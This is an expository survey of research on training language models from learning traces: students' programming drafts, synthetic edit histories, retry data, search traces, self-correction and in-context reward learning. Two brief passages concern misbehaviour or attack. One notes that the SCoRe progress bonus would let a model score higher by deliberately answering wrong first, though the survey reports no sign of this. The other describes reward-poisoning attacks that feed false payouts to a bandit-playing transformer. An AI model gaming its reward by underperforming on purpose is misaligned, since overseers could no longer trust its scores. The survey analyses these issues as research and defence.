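Centaur learned from people's choices in psychology experiments. Programming students leave a richer record, because they run a draft, look at the result, change something and run it again. A model trained on such drafts could learn how beginners go wrong, how they recover, or only what their finished programs tend to look like. Ross and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using the traces from Pencil Code.

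### A million students on Pencil Code

The 3.8 million traces come from more than a million students, and each has an anonymised student ID and a title such as "snowman". Ross and colleagues continued training GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on several forms of this data. One model trained on full traces and another on only the last program of each trace. A third trained on synthetic traces, which build up the last program one instruction at a time, without detours. Two more trained on smaller samples of the real and synthetic traces, each with as many tokens as the set of last programs. They also ran the comparison with OLMo-2, which has a billion weights.

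Each model also learned a student embedding, a list of 768 numbers for each student, which it received before the text of the trace. The embedding can store information specific to that student.

To find out what carries over to new cases, Ross and colleagues held out 2% of the students and 2% of the titles, and trained on 80% of the remaining data. This gave them four test sets:

| | Title seen in training | Title not seen |
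|---|---|---|
| **Student seen in training** | Familiar student, familiar title, new combination | Familiar student, new title |
| **Student not seen** | New student, familiar title | Both new |

They gave the models only a student and a title, then used BLEU to compare the generated programs with what the student had written. BLEU scores how much two texts overlap in short runs of tokens, from 0 to 1. With familiar students and titles, the GPT-2 model trained on full traces came closer to the students' final programs than the one trained on synthetic traces, and about as close as the one trained only on final programs. Its programs were also more varied.

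OLMo-2 scored 0.284 when trained on real traces, slightly better than the 0.262 it scored when trained on the same number of tokens of final programs alone. This is a little surprising, since many of the tokens in a trace are drafts, so the trace model presumably saw fewer finished programs. Both models did poorly on unseen titles, scoring 0.059 and 0.042. Many titles, such as "somethingforclass", give no hint of what the program does, and Ross and colleagues noticed that the model did much better with descriptive titles such as "spike function". They also suggest that the advantage of traces grows with model size, but two models from different families are weak evidence for that.

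### Steps away from the goal

Goal backtracking is the share of edits that take a program further from its final form. An invented trace illustrates it. A student wants to draw a snowman's body and head. In Pencil Code, `dot` draws a filled circle, `fd` moves the pen forward and `rt` turns it to the right. The last column shows how many lines the student would have to add or remove to reach the final program.

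| Version | Program | Distance from the final version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `dot skyblue, 100` | 2 |
| 2 | `dot skyblue, 100`; `dot skyblue, 60` | 1 |
| 3 | `dot skyblue, 100`; `dot skyblue, 60`; `rt 90` | 2 |
| 4 | `dot skyblue, 100`; `fd 80`; `dot skyblue, 60` | 0 |

In version 2 the head is invisible because it lies on top of the body. The student tries turning the pen, which doesn't help, then realises that it has to move. One of the three edits increased the distance, so the backtracking ratio is 1/3.

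The measure treats the student's last program as the goal from the start. If a student gave up on a snowman and drew a tree instead, sensible work on the snowman would look like backtracking. The measure also can't distinguish a blunder from an experiment. The useless turn in version 3, for example, may have taught the student that turning and moving are different.

The model trained on real traces tended to backtrack where the students had. The correlation was only slightly weaker for students it had never seen, so much of the information must come from the title. It was also stronger for titles common in the training data. This makes sense if certain assignments lead most beginners to make the same mistakes. The model trained on synthetic traces matched the students' edits well only for small additions, the one kind of edit in its training data.

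### What the model stores about a student

Ross and colleagues looked for this information inside the network using probes, which are simple predictors that take the network's internal numbers as input. If a probe predicts a property well, those numbers must contain information about it. From the model's representation of an unfinished trace, probes could predict whether the student would backtrack later, how many more attempts they would make, how long they would continue and whether the final program would run. The probes did better on all four than control probes trained on shuffled representations. The student embedding alone predicted several of a student's averages, including how often they backtracked and how many comments they wrote.

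A probe doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes a program, but adapting the model to new students comes closer to testing this. Ross and colleagues trained only the part of the model that produces the student embedding, using a new student's first few traces. A single trace was enough to make the model's later programs more like the student's own, and the gains levelled off after about four. The match in backtracking improved slightly over the first two traces and then stopped improving. The model therefore seems to learn what a student writes more readily than how often the student backtracks.

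The embedding also gives each student one fixed set of numbers, although some students may have used the site for years. A trace shows a student improving one program, and the model can learn from that. But the trace doesn't show what the student learned between the snowman and a much harder program a year later, except perhaps indirectly through the dates.

### Getting a broken program to run

For the recovery experiment, Ross and colleagues took drafts that failed to run from students whose traces were not in the training data. They gave each model the trace up to the failed draft and let it generate the rest. The model trained on real traces reached a working program in 60% to 64% of cases, compared with 39% to 45% for the model trained on synthetic traces.

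That comparison is lopsided because the second model was trained only on traces that add lines, and adding a line rarely fixes a misspelt colour. Ross and colleagues therefore trained another model on artificial traces that add and delete any number of lines anywhere in the program. Such edits can turn any program into any other, but the model recovered in only 40% or 41% of cases. The researchers think this is because the artificial edits treat all lines alike, whereas students' mistakes cluster in certain places, such as function definitions.

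A program counts as recovered if it runs without an error, so deleting the faulty line would count even if the program then drew the snowman without a head.

They also replaced the student's embedding with that of a "strong student", who had written many traces and rarely backtracked. The trace model then recovered more often, but its final programs resembled the original student's less. New students start with a random embedding, so some of the gain may come from having any trained embedding. Testing a weak student's embedding would have settled this. The model also needed fewer attempts when the next version had a later timestamp, presumably because students who pause for longer change more at once.

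### Asking a model to make mistakes

Models can produce convincing beginners' mistakes without training on any student's drafts. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi (2026) gave experts 401 pieces of Java code written by students or models. The experts didn't know which were which. They found the models' errors functionally indistinguishable from real ones, but on problems that students struggled with more, the models' errors became more varied and less like students'.

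A model can also make one particular mistake consistently when asked to. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models 60 questions about what short programs do and asked them to answer as if they held a named misconception. One program uses `and` to check that a list isn't empty and that its first item is 1. Python stops at the first check if the list is empty, but a student who thinks it always evaluates both will expect an error. Claude Opus 5 gave the answer that fitted the misconception 96.7% of the time. Qwen3-coder, an open model tuned for programming, did so only 45.0% of the time, against 86.7% for the ordinary Qwen3 of the same size. Qwen3-coder's written reasoning began with the misconception and then switched to solving the problem.

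Yeltekin attributes this to training on large amounts of correct code. That explanation fits this pair of models, but among the smallest Qwen models, the coding version kept to the misconception more often, 53.4% to 38.3%. The task is also fairly easy, since the model knows the misconception and the wrong answer is one of the options. A simulated student has to make the right mistake without being told which one, then take a realistic amount of time to fix it.

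### Repairing at a student's pace

*ParaStudent* (Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on 6,911 submissions from an introductory course at Berkeley. Students could resubmit until every test passed, and an AI tutor gave them advice after a failed attempt. The models predicted a student's next submission from up to ten earlier ones, with or without the tutor's advice.

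Real students' pass rates started low, rose slowly and jumped at the final attempt. The fine-tuned models closely matched this pattern, and their work stayed untidy, as the students' did. GPT-5 and the ordinary Qwen models were prompted to behave like novices but passed most of the tests from the start.

Models can match the results of a whole class much more easily than those of one student. On problems absent from the training data, one fine-tuned model's distribution of pass rates was almost identical to the students', with a distance of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its pass rates for individual submissions were off by 0.286 on average, compared with 0.576 for GPT-5. Some of that error is unavoidable, because even a perfect simulator can't predict exactly when a student will work out the answer.

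The tutor's advice made the predictions slightly better, cutting the average error in pass rate on new problems from 0.296 to 0.270 for the coding model and from 0.302 to 0.286 for the other model. A student's trace is usually hard to copy because the student knows things the model can't see, and the advice shows the model at least one source of help that the student had.

Niousha and colleagues then asked whether the models used advice as students do. Another language model judged which sentences of advice had influenced the next draft and whether the student had applied them correctly. Given two real traces, one in which the student applied the advice unusually well and one in which the student didn't, the fine-tuned coding model's simulations ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time. The prompted models' simulations did so 51% to 58% of the time, little better than chance. The gap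 was much smaller when the test was only whether the advice had any influence. So the prompted models do react to advice, but they apply it too successfully, while the fine-tuned models come closer to the students' partly successful repairs.

Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas (2026), in *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, turned each trace into a dialogue where the model writes the student's submissions and the course's automatic grader responds. In their example, a student has to compute an average. The first draft uses a variable that doesn't exist, and the grader returns the error message. The second runs, but it starts the total at the first number and then adds that number again, so it passes one test in eight. The third starts the total at zero and passes every test.

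The grader's messages helped slightly. With them, the grades of the smaller model's programs differed from the real students' grades by an average of 0.218, compared with 0.237 with the code alone. For the larger model, the average differences were 0.207 and 0.215.

A bigger problem was that the models solved the tasks too soon. GPT-5-mini was still working at only 34% of the points where the real student was, having already submitted a perfect program at the rest. The researchers' two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, were still working at 53% and 57% of these points before fine-tuning and at 92% after it. Koutcheme and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the student's actual next submission to the same student's first later submission with a different grade. Since most students improve, this mainly discourages the model from getting ahead of the student. The share rose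 to 98% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. Laskin and colleagues had done the reverse when they dropped nine episodes in ten from their learning histories, which made the model improve faster than its source. The choice of training examples can evidently speed up or slow down a model's improvement.

These models learned from fairly successful beginners. Koutcheme and colleagues removed programs that didn't compile and traces that never passed a test, and 98% of the remaining test traces ended with full marks. The results therefore provide little evidence about students who get stuck and give up.

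### The right mistake from the right student

These comparisons of grades or program text don't show whether the model makes the same mistake as the student. *KASER* (Duan, Fernandez and Lan, 2026) measured this for students' first submissions to a problem. It listed the errors in the real program and the predicted one, then divided the number of errors they shared by the number of distinct errors across both. A model fine-tuned on student code scored 0.115 on a Java course and 0.153 on a Python one, even though it had an estimate of each student's mastery of the skills involved.

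Models fine-tuned on real student code often still wrote correct programs. The averaging that helped the chess models is probably part of the reason, since a correct program can be the most likely one even when most students got it wrong, as long as they made different mistakes. Syntax errors were the hardest to reproduce, probably because language models have learned so thoroughly to avoid them.

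Duan and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewards the model for matching the student's code and errors, and for producing varied programs. This raised the overlap between an individual student's predicted and real errors to 0.157 and 0.178. For a whole class on an unseen problem, the overlap was 0.75 and 0.82, though ordinary fine-tuning had already reached 0.70 and 0.76. A teacher could use such a model to predict which mistakes a class will make, but it would not reliably predict which students will make them.

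### Does the gain come from the student or from the steps?

Training a model on the steps of writing a program can help it even if no learner took those steps. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, introduced LintSeq, a method that generates a synthetic edit history for a finished program. LintSeq deletes a random line and runs a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without executing it. If the deletion has broken other lines, for example because they use a variable that no longer exists, it deletes those too. It repeats this until nothing is left, then reverses the sequence to get a series of insertions that builds the program from nothing without introducing an error the linter can detect at any step. Ross and colleagues based their synthetic traces on this idea.

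Piterbarg and colleagues used LintSeq to make five histories for each of about 89,000 programs. They then fine-tuned models on either the histories or the original programs, for the same number of training steps. The table shows how often two small models solved a problem on the first try in two standard sets of programming tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Finished programs | LintSeq histories |
|---|---|---|---|
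| 150 million weights | HumanEval | 9.1% | 12.8% |
| 150 million weights | MBPP | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| 400 million weights | HumanEval | 11.3% | 13.4% |
| 400 million weights | MBPP | 15.5% | 19.4% |

The standard errors are around two points, so no single row is convincing, but four larger models with up to 14 billion weights also had average gains of 1.1 to 4.3 points across four sets of tasks. The advantage grew when the models had many tries at each problem, because their attempts were more varied. Piterbarg and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up in *D3* and found gains of 3 to 6 points for two Llama models. Their dataset has 8 billion tokens made from 850,000 Python files, and each series of edits comes with an explanation written by a language model.

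The steps a program is cut into have to follow how its parts depend on one another. When Piterbarg and colleagues deleted random lines without using the linter, the small models solved 24% to 30% fewer problems than with LintSeq, although the histories had about the same number of edits. On HumanEval, the LintSeq models solved more problems than models trained on finished programs, even though they made more errors of the kind a linter detects, so fewer careless errors can't explain the gain.

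Much of the benefit for writing correct programs comes from the format, which doesn't require a learner. None of these experiments compared LintSeq with students' traces on the same programming tasks, so students' traces might add a further benefit. They might also do harm, since a model that copies students' drafts faithfully will copy their bugs.

The trace format alone may not teach a model to recover from errors. LintSeq histories contain no deletions, so a model trained only on them has no examples of removing a mistake. Ross and colleagues' artificial traces do include deletions, but models trained on them still recovered from errors less well than models trained on real traces. This is the best evidence here that real traces contain something the format doesn't supply. But the artificial edits were random, and a random deletion almost never repairs a program. Real traces contain thousands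 of broken programs followed by working ones, and the advantage could come entirely from those repairs, whether or not students made them.

A fairer control would insert the kinds of mistakes beginners make into finished programs and then correct them, with no student involved. If a model trained on these synthetic traces recovered as often as the one trained on real traces, the student's own path would be unnecessary, much as the learner was in the noise-distillation experiments. Someone would still have to know which mistakes beginners make and where, and the most direct way to find out is to collect students' drafts.

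## Does training on mistakes and their corrections teach a model to correct itself?

If a model learns to fix broken programs from the repairs in students' drafts, other retry data, which pair a mistake with its correction, should help too. But a model trained to predict mistakes might also learn to make them.

Suppose a solution to a problem $x$ contains an error $e$, a retraction $b$ such as "wait, that's wrong", and a correction $c$. The usual training loss for this stretch of text is

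$$-\log P_\theta(e \mid x) - \log P_\theta(b \mid x, e) - \log P_\theta(c \mid x, e, b).$$

The term for $e$ trains the model to make the error, the term for $b$ trains it to notice an error already in the context, and the term for $c$ trains it to make the repair. Some researchers therefore mask the error: they keep $e$ in the context but leave its term out of the loss. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses a loss of this kind, with the faulty start of a solution as fixed context and only the recovery as the target. In training on clean solutions, by contrast, the loss is $-\log P_\theta(c \mid x)$, and the model gets no examples of what to do after $e$.

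A model trained on errors doesn't necessarily make many of its own, even without masking. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a correct step can still be the most likely one even when half the steps in the data are wrong, as long as the errors vary. The chess models benefited from the same averaging over varied errors.

### False starts in arithmetic

Ye and colleagues tested retry data on computer-generated school math problems about quantities that depend on one another. The numbers wrap around at 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy, so the hard part is choosing what to work out next. Models trained on these problems mostly go wrong by starting to calculate a quantity before they know everything it depends on.

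To imitate this mistake in the retry data, a program inserts, with a fixed probability before each step, a quantity that can't be computed yet, followed by a retraction marker. In an invented example, Ann has 3 more pens than Bob, Bob has twice as many as Cy, and Cy has 4. The solution might read "Ann's pens, retract; Cy's pens, 4; Ann's pens, retract; Bob's pens, 8; Ann's pens, 11."

Every model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens, so models with more errors in their data saw fewer problems. On one set of problems that took 23 operations, beyond the 15 in training, accuracy rose from 78% with clean training data to 94% with data in which the chance of a false start was 0.5. The table gives average accuracy over all the tests.

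| Chance of a false start before each step | Real errors | Real errors, masked | Steps borrowed from later in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data) | 91.8% | | |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 74.6% |

Masking made almost no difference. The models also made few false starts, retracting fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average when the chance of a false start in the training data was 0.2.

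The last column covers an easier way to make retry data. The program takes a step from later in the same solution and inserts it as a fake mistake. This requires no understanding of the problem, but the solver could already have worked out some of the inserted steps. The model therefore also learns to retract good steps, which is presumably why this method does so much damage at 0.5.

Noticing an error was much easier than repairing it. In models trained only on clean solutions, a small classifier attached to the network could predict with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, but it recognised only about 60% of the models' own mistakes. When Ye and colleagues used such a classifier to make a model back up and try the step again, accuracy on one of the hardest tests rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with 95% for a model trained on retry data.

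Adding retry data after pretraining worked only with a lot of training. Low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added weights, left average accuracy between 85.2% and 92.9%, compared with 91.8% before fine-tuning. Masking did help here, raising the average from 85.2% to 90.5% with the smallest update. Continuing to train all the weights raised the average to 96.9%, but took as many tokens as the original training. Ye and colleagues conclude that retry data belong in pretraining, which may be too general a conclusion from models trained only on one family of clean arithmetic problems. *RetrySQL* (2025) reports a smaller gain with a model that could already program. Continued training on database queries with inserted errors raised its accuracy by about 4 points more than the same training without them.

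The arithmetic experiments also make correction unusually easy. The inserted error is the kind the models make anyway, and the retraction follows immediately, before any later step depends on the error.

### Searches with the dead ends left in

A dead end in a search is a milder mistake, because the searcher often can't know beforehand which branch will work. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example from Countdown, a game in which the player combines the given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and the target is 10. The searcher starts with 2 × 5 = 10 but still has to use the 3, which gives 13 or 7. It backtracks and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. Then it tries 2 + 3 = 5 and finishes with 5 + 5 = 10. A clean solution would contain only those last two sums.

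Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained two identical models, with 250 million weights each, on 500,000 Countdown problems with four numbers each. One trained on complete searches by 12 simple search programs, and only 57% of those searches reached the target. The other trained on the direct route to the answer for every problem. On new problems, the search-trained model solved 51.3% and the other solved 25.7%, although the search-trained model had seen about 215,000 fewer correct solutions.

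The model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had copied, but unlike them it had to do the arithmetic itself. Further training on its own successful searches added about 5 points, and reinforcement learning added about 6. The improved models solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 programs had solved.

Comparing one answer from each model favours the search-trained model, because it can try dozens of combinations in that answer while the direct model makes a single attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation at test time. The direct model used its share to make many independent attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The direct model now beat the search-trained model on Countdown, but the search-trained model still won on hard Sudoku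 puzzles.

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to search depth. A four-number Countdown answer has only three steps, so a fresh attempt has a fair chance of getting them all right. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and one wrong digit early on spoils everything after it. Independent attempts also help only when something can check them, which is easy in both games but not for tasks such as writing an essay.

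The quality of the recorded search matters too. The program that generated the Sudoku data solved 98% of its puzzles, but the one that generated the Countdown data solved only 57%, and the Countdown model copied its weaknesses, tending to make many mistakes on the same problems where the program had made many. Increasing the network from 3 million to 144 million weights improved the direct model but not the search-trained one. When Qin and colleagues left one step out of each recorded search, so that the network had to work it out internally, the search-trained model improved and roughly matched the direct model.

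After reinforcement learning on the same Countdown problems, the search-trained model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, and its successes overlapped less with those of the program it had learned from. The direct model also got much better at solving problems on the first attempt, but its attempts became so alike that making more of them hardly helped. Here the copied habit of backtracking was most valuable as a starting point for further learning, even though the copied strategy was poor.

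### Whose mistakes are in the data?

In these games, a program supplied both the errors and the corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, in which a general language model has to improve its own answer without being told whether it is wrong. In one example, the model is told that $n$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and has to find the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7. It correctly reduces this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gives the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, gets 24, and correctly answers 3.

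They collected pairs of Gemini 1.5 Flash's attempts at competition math problems, then fine-tuned the same model on these pairs in several ways. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
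| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers repeated | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on wrong answers corrected to right ones didn't learn when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged to the paired data made the model stop changing its answers at all. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". It is a reasonable way to fit the training data, because a model that has learned to give the right answer straight away has nothing left to correct.

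The other problem is that the recorded mistakes differ from the model's own. Suppose 100 recorded mistakes are 80 arithmetic slips and 20 misread questions, and a model learns to repair 90% of the slips and 10% of the misreadings. It can repair 74 of the 100. But the training has also improved its arithmetic, so on new problems it makes only 10 slips for every 20 misreadings. It repairs 9 of those slips and 2 of the misreadings, or about 37% of its mistakes, although it is as good at each kind of repair as before.

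This can happen even when the model produced the recorded mistakes, as it did here, because fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its new ones. The same gap appeared in programming, where training on paired answers raised a model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%. DAgger dealt with a similar problem in imitation learning by collecting corrections on the states the clone reaches.

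Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, instead has the model practise on its current mistakes. In the first stage, reinforcement learning improves the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, which are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a bonus for progress, the total is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1).$$

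If $\alpha$ is 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer scores 3, giving two right answers scores 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. The model could therefore get the highest reward by deliberately answering wrong first and then correcting itself. There is no sign that it did so in mathematics, where its first attempts became more accurate.

In mathematics, SCoRe turned an accuracy loss of 11.2 points between attempts into a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. In programming, the model did learn to fix more errors, and the share of all problems where a wrong program became right nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

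### Agents that start from their own failures

By 2026, many researchers training language models for multi-step tasks, such as using a command line, were building retry data from the student's own failures. *ReTerm* (2026) gives a stronger model the history of a failed attempt, records how it recovers, and trains the student on about 10,000 of these recoveries, with the loss covering only the stronger model's part. *Open-OmniCoach* (2026) finds a confirmed error in a failed run by a video-analysis agent, keeps the faulty draft, and has a teacher write the correction after it. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) likewise masks the faulty actions of agents that work with satellite images, but keeps the error messages and the recovery. These methods reduce the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found, but any fixed set of failures will become outdated as the student changes.

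The best evidence that training on recoveries teaches a model something specific comes from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), in which agents take over half-finished computer tasks that already contain an error. Fine-tuning a model on 8,577 verified recoveries raised its score for recognising the error by 13 to 17 points and its score for partly completing the task by 6 to 16. A control model trained on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same tasks improved much less, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the gains. These gains also carried over to failures produced by two other agents. But the trained model still rarely recovered fully when it took over late, after other work had come to depend on the error.

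Agents can also learn from failures without learning to retry. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with an expert's run through a task. At each step, the agent proposes some actions of its own and observes their outcomes in the environment. One version trains the agent to predict these outcomes, such as the error message after an invalid date, and then to imitate the expert. In the other, the agent compares the outcomes, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on the explanation followed by that action. Neither version rewards the agent for producing the bad action.

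Learning to predict outcomes and training on explanations both beat plain imitation in all eight environments. On a simulated shopping site, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 47.3% of the time after imitation alone, 58.6% after also learning to predict outcomes, and 58.2% after training on explanations. The explanations helped only when they drew on real consequences. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its success rate fell to 25.0%. In an unfamiliar set of household tasks, predicting outcomes raised the same model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%.

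An agent's success rate can rise because it corrects itself more often or because it makes fewer mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the two by testing a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning on the same mistakes. It takes 191 runs, about half from each model, interrupted just after a request to a tool has failed, and gives each model one more action. The trained model corrected the request 41.4% of the time and the base model 27.2%.

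Leaving an error in the context can lead a model to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that small models become more likely to make a request after seeing it fail. Among a fixed set of options, the probability of the failed request rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from having the request's exact text in the context, much as the smallest Gemma model kept choosing whichever slot-machine arm filled its recent history. Replacing the text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A model trained on retry data therefore has to learn both to fix the error and to avoid copying it.

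### Learning the word "wait" without the habit

Retry data usually contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", which a model can easily copy. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues tested how much these phrases matter. They took a reasoning model's correct solutions to 4,618 problems, which were full of second thoughts and changes of approach, damaged them in different ways, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

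| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen model) | 56.7% |
| Undamaged solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers instead | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two thirds of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Wrong answers and missing keywords in the training traces did little harm. Most of the 3.2 points lost to wrong answers came from three problems in a 30-problem competition. Breaking the connections between steps, however, removed the whole benefit. A model trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used reflective words 45 times as often as the original model but solved fewer problems. A model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively",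 when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

A model therefore learns correction from how one step responds to another, and an expert's trace can show this as well as a beginner's can. Low-rank fine-tuning worked about as well here as training all the weights, unlike in the arithmetic experiments. Qwen's earlier training probably included many corrections, so fine-tuning may only have had to bring out an ability it already had.

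Words such as "but" or "however" can still help a model that can already make the correction. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models could correct an error in someone else's text but often missed the same kind of error in their own. They were more likely to correct their own error when forced to continue with one of these words after it. The models that didn't usually correct themselves had mostly trained on examples in which such words were rare.

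Where a model uses reflective words can help show whether it has learned more than the vocabulary. *OPD-Aha* (2026) followed a model learning to reason about images. Early in training, reflective words became more likely everywhere. Later, the increase faded at most points but stayed strong just before the recorded reasoning changed course. This suggests the model had learned when to reconsider, though it could still reconsider and get the answer wrong.

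Another test counted attempts at self-correction separately from successes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) interfered with a model's activations to push its answers off topic, then checked whether it stopped and started again. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on artificial self-corrections made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer, so counting restarts alone would have made the training look successful. The researchers tried only one training recipe, and another might work better.

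Even a rise in corrected answers can mislead if the model knows its first answer was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, it can switch to the other answer and be right every time. With four options, a random choice among the remaining three is right a third of the time. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) therefore compared models that wrote themselves a hint with models that were told only that their answer was wrong and asked to answer again. Simply asking again produced small, inconsistent gains, some of which came from lucky changes of answer. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by never telling the model whether its first answer was right, so a model that changed its answers at random would have made many correct answers wrong.

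## Do models become sensitive to reward?

Kumar and colleagues trained a model to correct itself without ever showing it a score. Many of the records in earlier experiments include scores, and a model trained on them could become sensitive to reward in three senses. It could use rewards as information about what to improve. It could infer a learner's goal from how the learner improves, even if the record omits the rewards. Or it could pursue the score itself, even by cheating. Each needs its own test, because a model can have one without the others.

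### Why an expert's rewards teach so little

A model learns to use rewards only if they help it predict the next action. In an expert's Dark Room record, they don't. The expert walks to the goal and stays there, so the square where it stopped already reveals the goal, and the row of 1s adds nothing. Once the context holds a complete episode,

$$P(a_t \mid \text{positions, rewards}) = P(a_t \mid \text{positions}).$$

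A network that ignores the rewards can therefore reach the same training loss as one that relies on them. A network might still rely on the rewards, since the two clues always agree, but training doesn't favour this.

In the middle episode, by contrast, the learner spends six steps on the goal at (6,5) and four on the square below it, (6,4), including the last two steps of the episode. A model that relied on the final position would predict that the learner returns to (6,4). The rewards indicate (6,5), where the learner's late episode ends, so a model that uses them predicts that episode better.

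If an expert-trained model has learned to infer the goal from positions instead of rewards, then when it acts on a new task it may mistake whatever square it stopped on for the goal. Random mistakes in the expert's traces would help, because they make rewards more useful for finding the goal and positions less reliable. This may partly explain why noise distillation works without traces from a learning agent.

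### Changing the rewards and nothing else

Models trained on learning histories must use rewards to some extent, because nothing else in their own Dark Room play reveals a new goal. But Laskin and colleagues never altered the rewards in a model's context, so it is unclear what information their models get from them. A model could infer from a high total that it is imitating a skilled learner, who wanders less. It could also use the position of each reward of 1 to work out where to go.

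Setting every reward to zero removes both clues. Shuffling the rewards within each episode removes only the clue about position, because the middle episode still has a return of 6 but its 1s fall on other squares. A model that then walked to those squares would be using the rewards to find the goal, while one that still walked to (6,5) would be relying on the learner's movements. Flipping the rewards is a harder test, because every square except the goal now gives a reward. A general learner should avoid (6,5), but a model that can only search for one rewarding square may do anything.

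The closest experiments use models that, like the decision-pretrained transformer, learned from best-action labels. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained transformers on random walks through small worlds, with the best action as the label, and then set the rewards in the context to zero. One of the worlds was a tree-shaped maze with 127 junctions and a reward at one dead end. The best move leads deeper into the maze at only six junctions, those on the route from the entrance to the reward. Almost everywhere else, it leads back towards the entrance.

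With the rewards set to zero, the model generally headed back towards the entrance unless it was already there. Heading back is still the right move at 120 of the 127 junctions, so the number of correct moves would barely change, even though the model had lost the information it needed to find the reward.

Fang and Rajan also studied how the model used the reward when it had one. The network seems to mark the remembered steps on the route to the reward, then check whether any of them involve its current junction. Letting the last layer look up only steps on that route did not affect the model's output, but letting it look up only steps off the route made the output worse. This is better evidence than a probe because it shows that the model's choice depends on the marked steps.

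In a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal, removing the rewards hardly changed the network's internal map of the grid. The model builds the map from how its moves change its observations, and uses the reward only to locate the goal. Finding such a map inside a network is therefore not a sign of reinforcement learning, since a model that had never seen a reward would have much the same map.

### When the rewards are lies

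Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, altered rewards while a decision-pretrained transformer played five slot machines with average payouts between 0 and 1. Each run lasted 500 pulls. On 40% of pulls, an attacker added a fixed amount to the payout shown to the model, with a different amount for each machine. The attacker had learned, within a budget, which amounts would reduce the model's earnings most.

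The table gives regret in true payouts. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Player | Honest payouts | Random false payouts | Attacker trained against this player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-pretrained transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| The same, trained further under attack | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |

The ordinary transformer uses the payouts it is shown, since its regret rose fivefold when they were false. It was less easily misled than Thompson sampling or UCB, perhaps because it had learned which payouts are typical of such games and gave less weight to implausible ones.

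Further training under attack cut the regret to 24.2. The label was still the best action under the true payouts, so the model learned to infer the likely true payout from a false one. But this training didn't help against random false payouts, so the model probably learned how typical attackers behave rather than to distrust payouts in general.

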